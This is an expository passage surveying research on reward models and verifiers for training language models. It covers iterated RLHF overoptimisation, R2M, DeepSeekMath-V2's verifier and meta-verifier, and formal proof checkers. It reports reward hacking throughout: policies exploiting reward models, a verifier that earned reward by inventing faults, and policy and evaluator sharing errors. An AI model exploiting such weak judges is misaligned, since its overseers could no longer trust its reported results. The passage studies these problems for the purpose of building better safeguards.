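Retraining is the feature of self-play that developers can copy most directly. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested it over four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models 70 or 160 million. In each round:

1. The latest policy writes pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chooses between them.
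2. The researchers train a new reward model on these choices, with or without those from earlier rounds.
3. They optimise a policy against the new reward model for 6,000 steps.

In the first round, gold reward collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, and fell below zero. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances. Reward models trained on the choices from all rounds gave the best results, but they had up to four times as much data, which reduces overoptimisation by itself. Reward models trained only on the latest choices also prevented the collapse, so recent data helped for reasons other than its amount.

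The gains faded after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. Wolf and colleagues did not train an adversary against the final reward model, so we can't tell whether it would have withstood the kind of attack that kept beating KataGo. The gold model's judgments were also as reliable for late answers as for early ones, which might not be true of human judgments.

Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. Policies that carried on from the previous round could not recover once they had overoptimised, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds. AlphaGo Zero avoided building on a bad round by requiring each new network to beat the old one before replacing it. Without an equivalent of winning, a developer has to rely on another learned judge or on people to decide whether to build on a new policy.

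Wolf and colleagues also combined the reward models from successive rounds. Averaging their scores was no better than using the latest model alone. Taking the lowest score worked much better with the larger reward models, and by the fourth round it nearly matched training on all the data.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead update the reward model after every training step. Full retraining that often would take too much computation, so their method, R2M, changes only the final scoring part. It also gives that part the policy's hidden states, the numbers the language model computes internally as it processes an answer. For each prompt, the answers with the highest and lowest scores become a new training pair.

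With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, R2M raised the win rate on a standard set of chat prompts from 30.2% to 38.2%. The reward model's accuracy on separate comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. Most of the benefit depended on the hidden states. Updating the scoring part without them gave a win rate of only 31.8%, and on a summarising task it scored 66.9%, compared with 75.3% when the reward model was left unchanged.

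R2M uses no new labels, which saves the cost of labeling but means that no outside source corrects its errors. If a flawed answer gets the highest score for a prompt, the next update treats it as the better answer and may raise its score further. The hidden states may contain enough information to prevent some of these errors, but accuracy on ordinary comparisons can't show whether they do.

### Verifiers that improve with the prover

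Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language fall between matters of opinion and games with exact rules. Experts mostly agree on whether such a proof is valid, but no program can check it by applying fixed rules to the text. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to check these proofs and used it as the reward model for training another to write them.

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, generated proofs, and had experts grade a sample of the proofs. A complete proof got 1, one with minor errors 0.5, and one with a fatal error 0. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its grade. At first, the verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right grade and inventing the faults, so they trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults were real. By the meta-verifier's own scoring, the average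 quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The prover also had to grade its own work. Its reward was 0.76 times the verifier's grade for the proof plus 0.24 times the quality of the self-assessment. A prover that wrote a worthless proof could still earn 0.24 by saying so and describing the faults correctly, but it earned nothing if it claimed the proof was perfect.

As the prover improved, the verifier began to miss faults on a single reading. The team used extra computation to label these harder proofs:

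1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade hold up, the proof gets that grade. If no reported fault holds up, it gets 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human grading, and its labels agreed well with experts in spot checks. It is the closest of these methods to AlphaGo Zero's training, because a slow, careful judgement provides the labels for training a fast one.

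Repeated reading works well for faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If each reading has an independent 10% chance of finding a fault, 64 readings miss it only about 0.1% of the time, but the extra readings don't help if the verifier never detects that kind of fault. Each prover also started as a copy of the current verifier, so the two may have shared blind spots, as the two sides in KataGo's self-play did. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle on shared errors.

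Experts graded the final contest proofs, so those scores don't come from the verifier. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the top human score was 90. For each problem, it kept a pool of proofs, generated 64 analyses of each proof, and revised the best ones until a proof passed all 64 or it had completed 16 rounds. A learned verifier evidently can withstand a good deal of optimisation when the task has a definite right answer and experts supply the first labels. Some of the paper's other comparisons, such as those with GPT-5 on DeepSeek's own set of problems, are weaker evidence because DeepSeek's verifier was the judge.

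### Exact checkers and open-ended work

A proof checker such as Lean replaces the learned judge. The prover writes in a formal language, and the checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A persuasive but invalid argument gets no reward, however long the prover trains. The checker labels each new attempt reliably and immediately, so retraining needs no graders, and a search can check partial proofs as it goes. Formal mathematics therefore has nearly everything that makes games suitable for this kind of training. It doesn't need an opponent, because the checker rejects every invalid step whether or not anyone is trying to exploit it.

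The remaining weak point is the statement to be proved. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a carelessly translated theorem may differ in meaning from the original. The checker will accept a proof of the wrong theorem, and it can't assess whether a theorem is worth proving.

Other automatic checks cover less. Program tests cover only some inputs, and comparing a final answer with the known one leaves the reasoning unchecked. Shao and colleagues point out that models trained on final answers often still write invalid proofs, because flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer gets the same reward as a correct argument.

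Most work has no exact checker, and recent evidence suggests that AI systems do worse on it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. Part of their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which expert reviewers gave two papers by AI agents scores of 2 and 1 on a conference scale from 1 to 6. The reviewers criticised poorly motivated experiments, conclusions that went far beyond the results, and prose that was almost impossible to follow.

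METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar pattern in November 2026. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's report on the findings. Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks, but when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its researchers judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

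Two papers and a handful of tasks are a small sample, and a missing checker is only one possible reason for the gap. Open-ended projects are also longer, and models may have fewer good examples of them to learn from. The result on philosophical arguments is the most relevant to reward models, because the models were asked to judge. A developer who used those models to reward better arguments would be training on weaker judgements than people could give, with no final result to correct them.
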